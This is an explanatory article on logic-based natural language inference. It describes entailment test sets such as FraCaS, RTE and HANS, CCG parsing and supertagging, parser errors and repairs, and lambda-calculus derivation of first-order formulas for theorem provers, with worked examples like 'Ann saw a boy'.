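# Checking natural language inference with first-order theorem provers: CCG parsing, lambda-calculus semantics and proof search

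## What do logic-based inference systems decide, and what are their parts?

Natural language inference (NLI), called recognising textual entailment (RTE) in older work, is the task of deciding whether a sentence, the hypothesis, follows from one or more other sentences, the premises. Computational linguists use it to measure how well a program handles meaning. Only the answers count, so researchers can give the same test to a neural network and a hand-built grammar. Most NLI systems today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled examples. Logic-based systems instead translate each sentence into a formula and use an automated theorem prover to search for a proof that the premises imply the hypothesis.

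Three short problems from MacCartney's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, a machine-readable edition of a 1996 test set, illustrate the three possible answers.

- **Entailment**: "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" entails "An Irishman won a Nobel prize".
- **Contradiction**: "No delegate finished the report" contradicts "Some delegate finished the report on time".
- **Neutral**: "An Irishman won a Nobel prize" leaves open whether an Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature. The prize may have been for physics.

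Some test sets label these answers yes, no and unknown. The first and third problems use the same two facts in opposite order, and the entailment holds in only one direction.

### Strict and loose entailment

In logic, premises entail a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation in which the premises are true. A single situation with true premises and a false hypothesis refutes the entailment, however unlikely that situation is. Logicians call such a situation a countermodel, and the Irish physicist is an example.

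FraCaS, made by Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, uses this strict test. Their *Using the Framework* (1996) specifies that the premises are the only information available unless otherwise noted for a problem. A problem that depends on Swedes being Scandinavian therefore includes the premise "Every Swede is a Scandinavian".

The RTE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2005, used a looser test, which was whether a reader would normally infer the hypothesis from the text. PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first challenge. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers told annotators to count an inference as true if it was very probable, even if it was not certain. One text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers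 labelled this "true", though they conceded that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) defines entailment by the looser test, saying that a text entails a hypothesis if a person with ordinary knowledge of language and the world can infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

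The two tests often give different results in practice. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, drew 150 problems at random from those that the third challenge had marked "yes". Three experts in logic or linguistics re-judged each problem and looked for unstated premises, and Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then settled on a verdict. Only 44 of the 150 entailments held as they stood. Another 64 held with a reasonable missing premise added, and 42 failed. The most common fault, with 12 cases, was treating a claim as a fact, such as concluding that mental health problems among the young are rising because the British Medical Association warns that they are. Another eight cases treated an intention or a permission as a completed action, such as concluding that a footballer "departed" in 1987 because his club allowed him to leave that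 year.

The exact split depends on judgment. In one pair, the text states that Philip Morris makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the brand. All three experts saw the same gap, but only two were willing to fill it with a premise. The figure of 44 matters most for a theorem prover, because a flawless prover given only the sentences would find proofs for those 44 pairs and lose marks on the other 106.

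### First-order notation

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about individuals. Two plain sentences are enough to introduce its symbols. The first is "Every boy is a person":

∀x (boy(x) → person(x))

Here *boy* and *person* are predicates, which are true or false of an individual, and *x* is a variable that stands for any individual. The sign ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies". The whole formula reads: for every x, if x is a boy, then x is a person. The second sentence is "Some boy did not run":

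∃x (boy(x) ∧ ¬run(x))

The sign ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not", so this formula means that at least one x is a boy and did not run. If the first formula had ∧ in place of the arrow, it would mean that everything is both a boy and a person.

A name such as *ann* stands for one fixed individual. The logic is "first-order" because ∀ and ∃ range only over individuals. It cannot directly express "Ann has every property that Bob has", which needs a quantifier over properties. Systems that use higher-order logic can express it.

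### Four stages, and one example

One example inference problem pairs the premise "Ann saw a boy" with the hypothesis "Ann saw a person". The premise is the first worked example in *Implementing Natural Language Inference for comparatives* (Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki, 2022), which describes a system with the four stages typical of the logic-based approach.

The **parser** first finds the structure of each sentence. It uses combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which each word's category determines what the word can combine with. For the premise, it joins "a" to "boy", then "saw" to "a boy", then "Ann" to "saw a boy".

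The **formula builder** follows that structure. Each word carries a piece of a formula, written in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, and the builder combines the pieces in the order in which the parser joined the words. The result for the premise is:

∃x (boy(x) ∧ ∃e (see(e) ∧ subj(e) = ann ∧ obj(e) = x))

The formula means that there is a boy x and an event e, where e is a seeing whose subject is Ann and whose object is x. Representing the event as an entity is the defining feature of event semantics. The hypothesis gets the same formula with *person* in place of *boy*.

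The **knowledge source** is needed to connect the two nouns. Without it, *boy* and *person* are unrelated symbols to the prover, and a situation in which Ann sees a boy who is not a person is a valid countermodel. The system therefore looks in WordNet, a dictionary database that links words by meaning, and adds the formula above for "Every boy is a person" as an axiom.

The **prover** takes the premise, the axiom and the hypothesis and searches for a proof. Haruta and colleagues use Vampire, a prover for first-order logic. The answer is entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if its negation follows, and neutral if neither does. A proof of the hypothesis exists in the example of Ann and the boy, so the answer is entailment.

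*Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?* (Bos, 2014) describes the same sequence of parser, formula, axioms and prover in an earlier system, Nutcracker. In any such pipeline, a mistake in an early stage affects the later ones. If the parser attaches a phrase to the wrong verb, for example, the prover will reason correctly about the wrong formula. But a researcher can read the output of each stage and see where the mistake arose.

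### Where the approach came from

In papers from around 1970, the logician Richard Montague interpreted fragments of English as exactly as logicians interpret artificial languages. He paired each grammatical rule for joining two phrases with a rule for joining their meanings. By the 1990s semanticists had several formalisms, including Montague's, and the European project FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics) set out to bring them closer together. Cooper and colleagues argued that understanding a language includes being able to draw inferences, so inference problems are the best test of how well a program handles meaning. They wanted to include problems whose conclusions do not follow, because a program could pass a test of only valid inferences by always answering yes. The project published its test suite in January 1996 but did not build a program to solve the problems. At the time,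 its members wrote, no commercial application had a substantial semantic component.

Patrick Blackburn and Johan Bos showed how to build a logic-based inference system in their 2005 textbook *Representation and Inference for Natural Language*. Their strategy, which Bos still followed in 2014, was to use the lambda calculus only to assemble formulas, keep the finished formulas first-order, and run existing provers on them while a second program searched for countermodels. The first RTE challenge also took place in 2005. Sixteen groups submitted results, and the organisers counted five systems with logical provers. Bos and Katja Markert entered one of the five, and that October they published *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning reported the first results of any system on FraCaS in 2007, using a method that reasons over the sentences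 themselves instead of over formulas. By then the third RTE challenge had attracted 26 teams, and at least seven of their systems used some form of logical inference.

### The test sets

The FraCaS problems resemble exercises for a semantics course. MacCartney counts nine topics, the largest being quantifiers (80 problems), temporal reference (75) and ellipsis (55). The original problems ended in questions, which he rewrote as declarative hypotheses. The answer is yes in 52% of problems, "don't know" in 27% and no in 9%. The remaining 12% have more complicated answers, such as "Yes, on one reading". Scores on single topics should be read with caution because the test set is small. Only 13 problems cover attitude verbs such as "know" and "believe", so one problem changes the score on that topic by almost eight percentage points. JSeM is the Japanese counterpart of FraCaS and, according to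 Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, extends it in several ways.

The RTE sets use real-world text. For RTE-1, annotators collected pairs that reflect the needs of seven applications. For question answering, for example, they took the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a news sentence about him, and turned the question and its answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". They and the organisers discarded about a third of the pairs as disputed or controversial, so the set has fewer debatable cases than ordinary text. In *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues took most of their examples from the output of actual systems to make them more realistic. RTE-3 added some texts of up to a paragraph and an optional pilot task with three answers instead of two.

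SICK dates from 2014. Its designers meant it for methods that compute the meaning of a phrase from statistics of word use, but its problems combine word knowledge with negation and quantifiers, and logic-based systems use it too. In a typical problem, the premise is that a puppy is rolling on its back, and the hypothesis is that a dog is rolling on its back.

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which covers inferences that replace an expression with a more general or more specific one. For example, "Some aliens saw doves" entails "Some aliens saw birds". "Few" reverses the direction, so "Few aliens saw birds" entails "Few aliens saw doves".

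In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that neural models answer yes whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, or matches one of its grammatical parts. Their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains many problems designed so that these shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, the premise "The student recommended the author, or the presidents believed the managers" is paired with the hypothesis "The student recommended the author". The hypothesis does not follow, even though all its words appear in the premise.

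Haruta and colleagues wrote the last set, CAD, to cover adjectives, comparatives, adverbs and quantifiers that the other sets miss. They took 13 problems from linguistics papers and made more by adding negation, changing numbers or swapping premise and hypothesis. A linguist checked the labels, but the team also built the system it tested on CAD, so the results are weaker evidence than results on a set written by outsiders. Twenty-nine problems have two labels, one for the strict meaning and one for what a speaker would normally convey. For example, "Bob saw four students" strictly entails "Bob saw three students", but someone who says the first in conversation normally implies that the second is false.

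| Test set | Size | Origin | Labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 346 problems, 154 of them with several premises | Examples constructed by semanticists | yes, no, unknown | MacCartney |
| RTE-1 | 567 development and 800 test pairs | News text and the web | true, false | PASCAL |
| RTE-2 | 1,600 pairs | Mostly output of actual systems | yes, no | Bar-Haim and colleagues; Giampiccolo and colleagues |
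| RTE-3 | 800 development and 800 test pairs | Mostly output of web-based systems | yes, no | Giampiccolo and colleagues |
| SICK | 4,927 test problems | Crowdsourcing and automatic generation | yes, no, unknown | Haruta and colleagues |
| MED (quantifier problems) | 1,189 problems | Crowdsourcing | yes, unknown | Haruta and colleagues |
| HANS | 30,000 problems | Automatic generation | yes, unknown | Haruta and colleagues |
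| CAD | 257 problems, 120 of them with several premises | Linguistics papers and variations on them | yes (110), no (70), unknown (77) | Haruta and colleagues |

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of all problems that a system answers correctly. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. That baseline is 50% on RTE-1 and HANS, 57% on SICK and 43% on CAD. On the comparatives section of FraCaS it is 61%, so a system with 60% accuracy there is below the baseline.

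Two further measures are precision, the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of the true entailments that the system finds. Suppose a set has 100 problems, 50 of them entailments, and a prover finds ten proofs, nine of them for real entailments. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 18%. If it answers "no entailment" everywhere else, its accuracy is 58%, which doesn't show that its proofs are reliable but few. The RTE-1 organisers used accuracy and a score weighted by the systems' confidence, but wrote afterwards that precision and recall would have been useful too, since some systems had recognised very few entailments. Bos defines recall differently, dividing by the number of all pairs, entailments or not, which would lower the prover's recall in the example from 18% to 9%.

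## How does a CCG parser find the structure of a sentence?

CCG, which the linguist Mark Steedman developed, keeps nearly all of its grammatical information in the words. A conventional phrase-structure grammar has a separate rule for each kind of phrase, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". CCG needs only a few general rules, because each word's category specifies what the word can combine with and what the combination produces. A parser therefore has to pick a category for every word and then find an order for combining them that yields a sentence.

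### Categories and rules

A handful of categories are atomic, among them S for a sentence, N for a noun, NP for a noun phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*, define the full set recursively:

- Every atomic category is a category.
- If X and Y are categories, then `X/Y` and `X\Y` are categories too.

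Both `X/Y` and `X\Y` describe a phrase that combines with a Y to form an X. The Y must be on the right for a forward slash and on the left for a backslash. The verb "ran" is `S\NP` because it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its left. The verb "saw" is `(S\NP)/NP`, which takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left. The article "a" is `NP/N`. Categories can nest to any depth. In "inspired by a carving", "by" is `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP`, which takes a noun phrase on its right and then a verb phrase on its left to form a longer verb phrase.

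The table gives the main rules in the form used in *Studies on Efficient Parsing and Logic-based Inference based on Combinatory Categorial Grammar* (Yoshikawa, 2020), a thesis by the developer of the parser depccg. X, Y and Z stand for any category.

| Rule | Left phrase | Right phrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward application | `X/Y` | `Y` | `X` |
| Backward application | `Y` | `X\Y` | `X` |
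| Forward composition | `X/Y` | `Y/Z` | `X/Z` |
| Backward composition | `Y\Z` | `X\Y` | `X\Z` |
| Forward crossed composition | `X/Y` | `Y\Z` | `X\Z` |
| Backward crossed composition | `Y/Z` | `X\Y` | `X/Z` |

Type-raising turns a single phrase of category X into `Y/(Y\X)` or `Y\(Y/X)`, so that instead of being an argument of its neighbour, the phrase becomes a function that takes the neighbour as its argument. Composition also has a generalised form for phrases that still lack several arguments. No language needs every rule. The English version of depccg has forward and backward application, forward composition, backward crossed composition, a rule for "and", and a short list of rules for single phrases, including type-raising.

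Application alone is enough for the premise "Ann saw a boy":

1. "a" (`NP/N`) and "boy" (N) give NP by forward application.
2. "saw" (`(S\NP)/NP`) and "a boy" (NP) give `S\NP`, again by forward application.
3. "Ann" changes from N to NP by a single-phrase rule, because the standard training data treats names as nouns.
4. "Ann" (NP) and "saw a boy" (`S\NP`) give S by backward application.

In each combination, the matching parts of the two categories cancel, much as in a fraction.

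The noun phrase "a boy that Ann saw" is harder. The verb "saw" must combine with an object on its right before it can take a subject, but here nothing follows it. Clark (2021), in *Something Old, Something New*, explains the CCG solution with the phrase "the agreement which the fund reached", and the same steps work for Ann and the boy:

1. "a" and "boy" give NP, as before.
2. Type-raising turns "Ann" from NP into `S/(S\NP)`, a sentence that lacks a verb phrase on its right.
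3. "Ann" (`S/(S\NP)`) and "saw" (`(S\NP)/NP`) give `S/NP` by forward composition. "Ann saw" is now a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on its right.
4. "that" has the category `(NP\NP)/(S/NP)`, so it combines with "Ann saw" by forward application to give `NP\NP`.
5. "a boy" (NP) and "that Ann saw" (`NP\NP`) give NP by backward application.

Crossed composition handles words that come between a verb and its object. In "it wasn't Black Monday", "n't" has the category `(S\NP)\(S\NP)`, which means it modifies a verb phrase on its left. But "was" is `(S\NP)/NP`, a verb without its object. Backward crossed composition joins "was" and "n't" into another `(S\NP)/NP`, and "Black Monday" then supplies the object.

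These rules matter for inference because the formula has to record who did what, even when the words are far apart. In "Anna wants to marry Kristoff", Anna is both the subject of "wants" and the person who would marry him. Yoshikawa points out that a standard dependency tree, which links each word to a single head, has no link between "Anna" and "marry", but the CCG derivation contains that information.

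Because of this flexibility, "Ann saw a boy" also has a second derivation, in which type-raising and composition build "Ann saw" first and the object comes last. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (Pareschi, 2026) uses "John loves Mary" to illustrate that the two orders produce the same meaning. The extra derivations don't change the formula, but they multiply quickly in long sentences, so many parsers use normal-form constraints to allow only one of the equivalent derivations.

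### Supertagging and search

Other ambiguities do change the meaning. In "John saw a girl with a telescope", either John or the girl has the telescope. If "with a telescope" describes the girl, the category of "with" is `(NP\NP)/NP`. If it describes the seeing, the category is `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP`. The parser's choice of category for "with" therefore determines the reading. Researchers call choosing the categories supertagging, and describe it as "almost parsing" for this reason.

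Supertaggers are trained on CCGbank. Julia Hockenmaier and Steedman made it by converting the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with hand-annotated trees, into CCG derivations. The usual split has 39,604 sentences for training, 1,913 for development and 2,407 for testing. The training sentences contain 1,286 different categories, 439 of which occur only once. By comparison, a conventional part-of-speech tagger chooses among about 50 tags.

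Clark reports that the standard supertagger of 2007, which used hand-designed features, chose the right category for 91.5% of words in the development sentences. The first neural tagger, a recurrent network from 2015, reached 93.1%, and a Transformer model from 2020 reached 96.2%. Sentences in CCGbank average 20 to 25 words, so 92% accuracy means about two wrong categories per sentence, and 96% means about one. A tagger can also give the parser several candidate categories for a word when the choice is uncertain. With this method, the 2007 tagger included the right category for almost 98% of words.

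The parser then looks for the best tree that the candidate categories allow. C&C, released by Stephen Clark and James Curran in 2007, scores whole trees with a statistical model and fills in a table of possible phrases from short to long. EasyCCG, by Mike Lewis and Steedman (2014), has a much simpler score. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its categories:

p(tree | sentence) = p(c₁ | sentence) × p(c₂ | sentence) × … × p(cₙ | sentence)

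Here c₁ to cₙ are the categories of the n words. The rules that join the words do not affect the score, so the program can use A* search, which always extends the most promising partial tree first. The program ranks each partial tree by an upper bound on the probability of any complete tree containing it. This bound is the product of the probabilities of the categories inside the partial tree and the highest category probability of each word outside it.

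Suppose that in "Ann saw a boy" the tagger's most probable categories for the four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.98, and that "saw" has a probability of 0.1 of being a noun (the tool). A partial tree made of the most probable categories has a bound of about 0.83, and one with "saw" as a noun has a bound of about 0.09. The program reaches a complete tree at 0.83 and stops without extending the partial tree that contains the noun. The bound is never lower than the probability of any complete tree built from the partial tree, so the first complete tree to reach the front of the queue is certain to be the most probable one. The search is exact in that sense, but the most probable tree under the model can still be the wrong tree.

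Categories do not settle everything. "A house in Paris in France" has two trees with identical categories, one in which France contains Paris and one in which "in France" describes the house. EasyCCG's model scores them equally and needs a fixed tie-breaking rule. Yoshikawa's depccg, first published in 2017, instead predicts a head for each word, meaning the word it attaches to, and multiplies in the probabilities of the heads:

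p(tree | sentence) = ∏ p(cᵢ | sentence) × ∏ p(dᵢ | sentence)

In this formula, dᵢ is the head of word i. A neural network that reads the sentence in both directions calculates all of these probabilities before the search begins, so A* search still works. On a laptop, depccg's search handled 115 sentences per second, compared with 17 for the search in neuralccg, a parser that runs a further network on each candidate phrase. The two parsers were almost equally accurate.

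### How accurate are the parsers?

Researchers usually measure a whole parser by its labelled F-score, which combines precision and recall over the links between words. According to the NLP-progress page *Combinatory Categorical Grammar*, the score takes account of the word, its category, the argument slot and the word that fills the slot. On the CCGbank test sentences, Yoshikawa reports 85.5% for C&C and 87.7% for depccg. Adding more than 1.7 million automatically parsed sentences to depccg's training data raised its score to 88.8%. In 2021, Clark combined a Transformer with a CCG grammar and reached almost 93%, with over half of all sentences entirely correct. *Holographic CCG Parsing* (Yamaki, Taniguchi and Mochihashi, 2023) reports results comparable to the best Transformer parsers.

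The newest figures seem to cover only supertagging. Bais and Deoskar (2026), in *Dynamic ordering in sequence generation in Transformers*, tested three taggers on a revised edition of CCGbank with finer categories. The best, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, was right on 95.2% of words. The revised categories make this hard to compare with the 96.2% from 2020, but the breakdown by frequency is informative:

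| Occurrences of the category in training | Number of categories | Test words | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 203 | 45,191 | 95.7% |
| 10 to 99 | 321 | 428 | 63.1% |
| 1 to 9 | 1,089 | 92 | 8.0% |

The two less frequent groups account for only 520 words, or about one word for every four test sentences, so they barely affect the overall accuracy. They matter more to a logic-based system, because one wrong category can make the formula for the whole sentence wrong. A left-to-right tagger assigned the correct category to 21% of words in the rarest group, although its overall accuracy was lower (93.9%).

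Inference systems have been slow to adopt the more accurate parsers. Mikami and colleagues used depccg in 2025, and Pareschi still listed EasyCCG and depccg as suitable parsers in a 2026 proposal for analysing the output of language models.

### From a wrong parse to a wrong answer

Haruta and colleagues found clear examples of parsing errors on HANS sentences. In the premise "The author who advised the lawyer supported the athlete", C&C took "The author who advised" as a noun phrase and "the lawyer supported the athlete" as a sentence that modifies it. The tree therefore contains the statement that the lawyer supported the athlete, which does not follow from the premise. C&C is a grammar-based parser, yet it made the mistake that HANS was designed to provoke in neural models. In another example, depccg parsed "The athletes presented in the library" as a noun phrase meaning "the athletes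 who were presented in the library". A noun phrase is not a claim, so the prover has no proper premise to work from.

Such errors can substantially lower inference accuracy. Yoshikawa cites an experiment by Koji Mineshima and colleagues (2016) on the Japanese test set JSeM, in which replacing the parser's trees with correct ones raised accuracy from 74.1% to 87.3% without any change to the logic.

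Replacing one imperfect parser with a better one has a much smaller effect. Yoshikawa tested three parsers on SICK in ccg2lambda, an inference system that uses the proof assistant Coq. Accuracy was 82.0% with C&C, 81.6% with EasyCCG and 82.0% with depccg, even though depccg's F-score on CCGbank is several points higher than C&C's. But the parsers made different mistakes, so combining C&C and EasyCCG raised accuracy to 83.1%, and adding depccg raised it to 83.8%. Some of the gain came from sentences such as "There is no dog barking", in which the older parsers sometimes took "barking" for a noun and "dog" for its modifier.

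Haruta and colleagues also ran their system with each parser separately and with all three together. When the answers differ, the system chooses as follows:

- If two parsers lead to "yes", the answer is "yes", whatever the third gives. The same holds for "no".
- If one parser leads to "yes" or "no" and the other two to "unknown", the single definite answer wins.
- If all three answers differ, the result is "unknown".

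| Test set | C&C | EasyCCG | depccg | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS, quantifiers | 82% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| FraCaS, adjectives | 86% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| FraCaS, comparatives | 61% | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| FraCaS, attitudes | 69% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| MED, no word knowledge needed | 93% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| MED, word knowledge needed | 88% | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| SICK | 76% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
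| HANS, entailments | 80% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| HANS, non-entailments | 85% | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| CAD | 52% | 53% | 92% | 92% |

The comparatives section has 31 problems, so the percentages correspond to 19 correct answers with C&C, 17 with EasyCCG and 28 with depccg. C&C only matches the majority baseline. But this isn't a fair test of the parsers, because the system repairs each tree before it builds a formula, and Haruta and colleagues designed those repairs by looking at depccg's output. A repair rule written for depccg's tree for "taller than Bob" may have no effect, or make the tree worse, when another parser builds the phrase differently. The large gaps on comparatives and on CAD, which is full of comparatives, fit that explanation. On SICK and MED, where comparatives matter less, the three parsers are within a few points of each other.

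The HANS results show a weakness in the combination rule. On non-entailments, the three parsers together score 83%, lower than each of them alone. The rule accepts a proof based on one bad parse even when the other two parses correctly yield no proof, so false proofs from all three parsers accumulate.

Yoshikawa's Japanese experiment is further evidence that a system can become tied to one parser. On JSeM, ccg2lambda scored 74.8% with an older parser, Jigg, and 69.4% with depccg, although depccg was better at linking Japanese phrases (91.5% against 87.5%). Yoshikawa suspects that the people who wrote the Japanese semantic templates, the rules that assign meanings to words, had studied Jigg's output and allowed for its errors. But depccg was also at fault, because it sometimes confused two kinds of clause that modify a noun, as in "a worker who wants to transfer" and "the reason why he wants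 to transfer". Its failure on one sentence, "Everyone at the meeting voted for a new chairman", made ccg2lambda fail four problems.

### Repairing the trees

Haruta and colleagues' system makes its repairs with 125 rewriting rules for Tsurgeon, a tool that finds patterns in trees and edits them. Some rules join fixed expressions such as "a lot of" into single words. Others insert unpronounced elements, such as a word before "tall" in "Ann is tall" that stands for the height that counts as tall. The system also uses part-of-speech tags to distinguish "tall" from "taller", which have the same category in CCGbank.

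Some of those tags are wrong. The tagger labelled "cleverer" as a noun, for example. To estimate how well the system would do without such errors, Haruta and colleagues corrected the tags and base forms of 23 words by hand and added two rules for fixed expressions. Accuracy on FraCaS adjectives rose from 82% to 95%, or three more problems out of 22. The corrections target words in the test problems, so the higher figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of performance on new text.

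Mikami and colleagues use Tsurgeon for Japanese comparatives too. They considered changing the parser itself but postponed it because retraining takes a lot of work. Someone first has to produce correct trees, which requires linguistic expertise, and a single inconsistent category can make a tree invalid. Yoshikawa reduced this work for new kinds of text by automatically converting existing dependency trees into CCG trees and training on those. The unlabelled F-score, which ignores categories, rose from 90.7% to over 95% on transcribed conversation, and from 88.5% to over 95% on mathematics problems such as "if CD = 8 and BE = 2, find AE". This method helps with a whole type of text, but it doesn't give a linguist a way to correct one particular error.

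In *Natural Language Inference with CCG Parser and Automated Theorem Prover for DTS*, a BriGap-2 workshop paper, Tomita, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) consider this a basic problem with neural CCG parsers. A CCG analysis depends mostly on the entries for individual words, so a linguist who finds a bad parse would like to know which entry is wrong, but a neural parser has no such entry to inspect. Depccg's error on "presented" in the HANS sentence is easy to see, but its cause lies somewhere in the network's learned weights. Correcting it often means editing the treebank and retraining, which may change how other sentences are parsed. Yamaki and colleagues likewise describe recent CCG parsers as accurate but dependent on "black-box neural architectures".

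Tomita and colleagues propose using lightblue, a Japanese parser that follows an explicit formal grammar with an entry for each word. After lightblue builds the meaning of a sentence, a type checker tests whether the parts fit together, for instance whether each function has an argument of the right kind. The meaning comes directly from the word entries, so a failed check points to a mistake in one of them. A linguist can then edit that entry without retraining anything.

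Tomita and colleagues ran a small test on 36 JSeM problems about verbs. The parser produced complete trees for 65 of the 72 sentences, and the system answered 24 problems correctly (67%), compared with 56% for ccg2lambda with its neural parser. Always answering "yes" would have scored 81%. They attribute seven of the 12 wrong answers to missing world knowledge, three to parsing and two to the prover.

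The type checker accepted every sentence that lightblue had parsed, so it found none of the errors in this test. A wrong parse can still pass type checking. In one problem sentence, "Taro was introduced to Hanako by Jiro", the parser misjudged the role of the particle *kara* ("from"). Tomita and colleagues traced this error to its source but concluded that adding or revising an entry for *kara* would not be enough, because whether the particle can mark an argument depends on the verb.

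## How does the lambda calculus turn a parse into a logical formula?

Each word has a lambda term that represents its piece of the formula. Wherever the parser joined two phrases, the formula builder combines their terms, usually by applying one to the other as a function.

### Functions and substitution

The term λx.boy(x) is a function that takes an individual and returns the statement that this individual is a boy. The λ marks x as a blank, and applying the function to *ann* fills the blank:

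(λx.boy(x))(ann) → boy(ann)

This step is called beta-reduction. It deletes the λ with its variable and puts the argument wherever that variable occurred. The argument can itself be a function. For example, λF.F(ann) takes any predicate F and returns the statement that F is true of Ann:

(λF.F(ann))(λx.boy(x)) → (λx.boy(x))(ann) → boy(ann)

Substitution can go wrong when two variables share a name. The term λy.∃x see(y, x) means "y saw something". If its argument is a variable also named x, direct substitution gives ∃x see(x, x), which means "something saw itself". Renaming the inner variable first avoids this and gives ∃z see(x, z). Bos (2011), in *A Survey of Computational Semantics*, compares the lambda calculus with unification, another way of filling blanks in formulas. Unification is faster, but the programmer has to prevent such name clashes, whereas the lambda calculus has renaming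 built in.

### Categories and types

Every term has a type, which determines what it can take as an argument. The two basic types are *e* for an individual (an entity) and *t* for a truth value. A predicate such as λx.boy(x) has the type e → t because it takes an individual and returns a truth value.

Each CCG category corresponds to one type:

| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | t | "Ann ran" |
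| N | e → t | "boy" |
| NP | (e → t) → t | "a boy" |
| `NP/N` | (e → t) → ((e → t) → t) | "a" |
| `S\NP` | ((e → t) → t) → t | "ran" |

The slash categories `X/Y` and `X\Y` both have the type of a function from the type of Y to the type of X, so whenever the grammar lets two phrases combine, their terms fit together. Names are a small exception in the templates of Haruta and colleagues. CCGbank gives "Ann" the category N, but its term is *ann*, of type e. The rule that changes N to NP turns this term into λF.F(ann), which has the normal type for a noun phrase.

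### "Ann saw a boy", reduction by reduction

Haruta and colleagues assign these terms to the four words (some variables have new names here to keep them apart):

| Word | Category | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | N, then NP | ann, then λF.F(ann) |
| saw | `(S\NP)/NP` | λP.λQ.Q(λy.P(λz.∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = z))) |
| a | `NP/N` | λF.λG.∃x(F(x) ∧ G(x)) |
| boy | N | λv.boy(v) |

In the term for "saw", P is the blank for the object and Q the blank for the subject. The article "a" takes two predicates and returns the statement that something satisfies both.

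The first step combines "a" with "boy":

(λF.λG.∃x(F(x) ∧ G(x)))(λv.boy(v))

→ λG.∃x((λv.boy(v))(x) ∧ G(x))

→ λG.∃x(boy(x) ∧ G(x))

The second step puts this result in the object blank of "saw":

λQ.Q(λy.(λG.∃x(boy(x) ∧ G(x)))(λz.∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = z)))

→ λQ.Q(λy.∃x(boy(x) ∧ (λz.∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = z))(x)))

→ λQ.Q(λy.∃x(boy(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x)))

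The last step applies "saw a boy" to "Ann":

(λQ.Q(λy.∃x(boy(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x))))(λF.F(ann))

→ (λF.F(ann))(λy.∃x(boy(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x)))

→ (λy.∃x(boy(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x)))(ann)

→ ∃x(boy(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = ann ∧ obj(e) = x))

No λ remains. That matters because the input language that Haruta and colleagues use for Vampire has no lambda terms.

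Other CCG rules have fixed effects on terms too. *Towards a large-scale formal semantic lexicon for text processing* (Bos, 2009) defines the effects of type-raising and composition. Type-raising turns a term a into λV.V(a), and composing f with g gives λz.f(g(z)), where z stands for the argument g still lacks. Because of these definitions, the second derivation of "Ann saw a boy", which builds "Ann saw" first, yields the same formula as the first. If A, B and *saw* are the terms for "Ann", "a boy" and "saw", type-raising turns A into λV.V(A), and composing this with *saw* gives λz.saw(z)(A). Applying that to B gives saw(B)(A), which the first derivation also computed.

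### Why a noun phrase takes a predicate

Montague treated all noun phrases as functions over predicates. "Every boy" is true of a predicate if all boys satisfy it, and "Ann" is true of a predicate if Ann satisfies it. It would be simpler to let "Ann" stand for Ann and give every noun phrase the type e, but no individual is "every boy" or "no boy". The grammar puts these phrases in the same category as "Ann", so they need the same type.

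Steedman uses the type e for noun phrases, but this requires more complicated categories for words such as "every". According to Bos, CCGbank's developers avoided those categories because they would have greatly increased the total number of categories. That is a practical reason to follow Montague when building formulas from the output of CCGbank parsers.

The benefit appears when "every" replaces "a". Its term is λF.λG.∀x(F(x) → G(x)), so "every boy" reduces to λG.∀x(boy(x) → G(x)). With the same term for "saw" as before, "saw every boy" becomes:

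λQ.Q(λy.∀x(boy(x) → ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x)))

Applying this to "Ann" gives:

(λF.F(ann))(λy.∀x(boy(x) → ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x)))

→ (λy.∀x(boy(x) → ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = y ∧ obj(e) = x)))(ann)

→ ∀x(boy(x) → ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = ann ∧ obj(e) = x))

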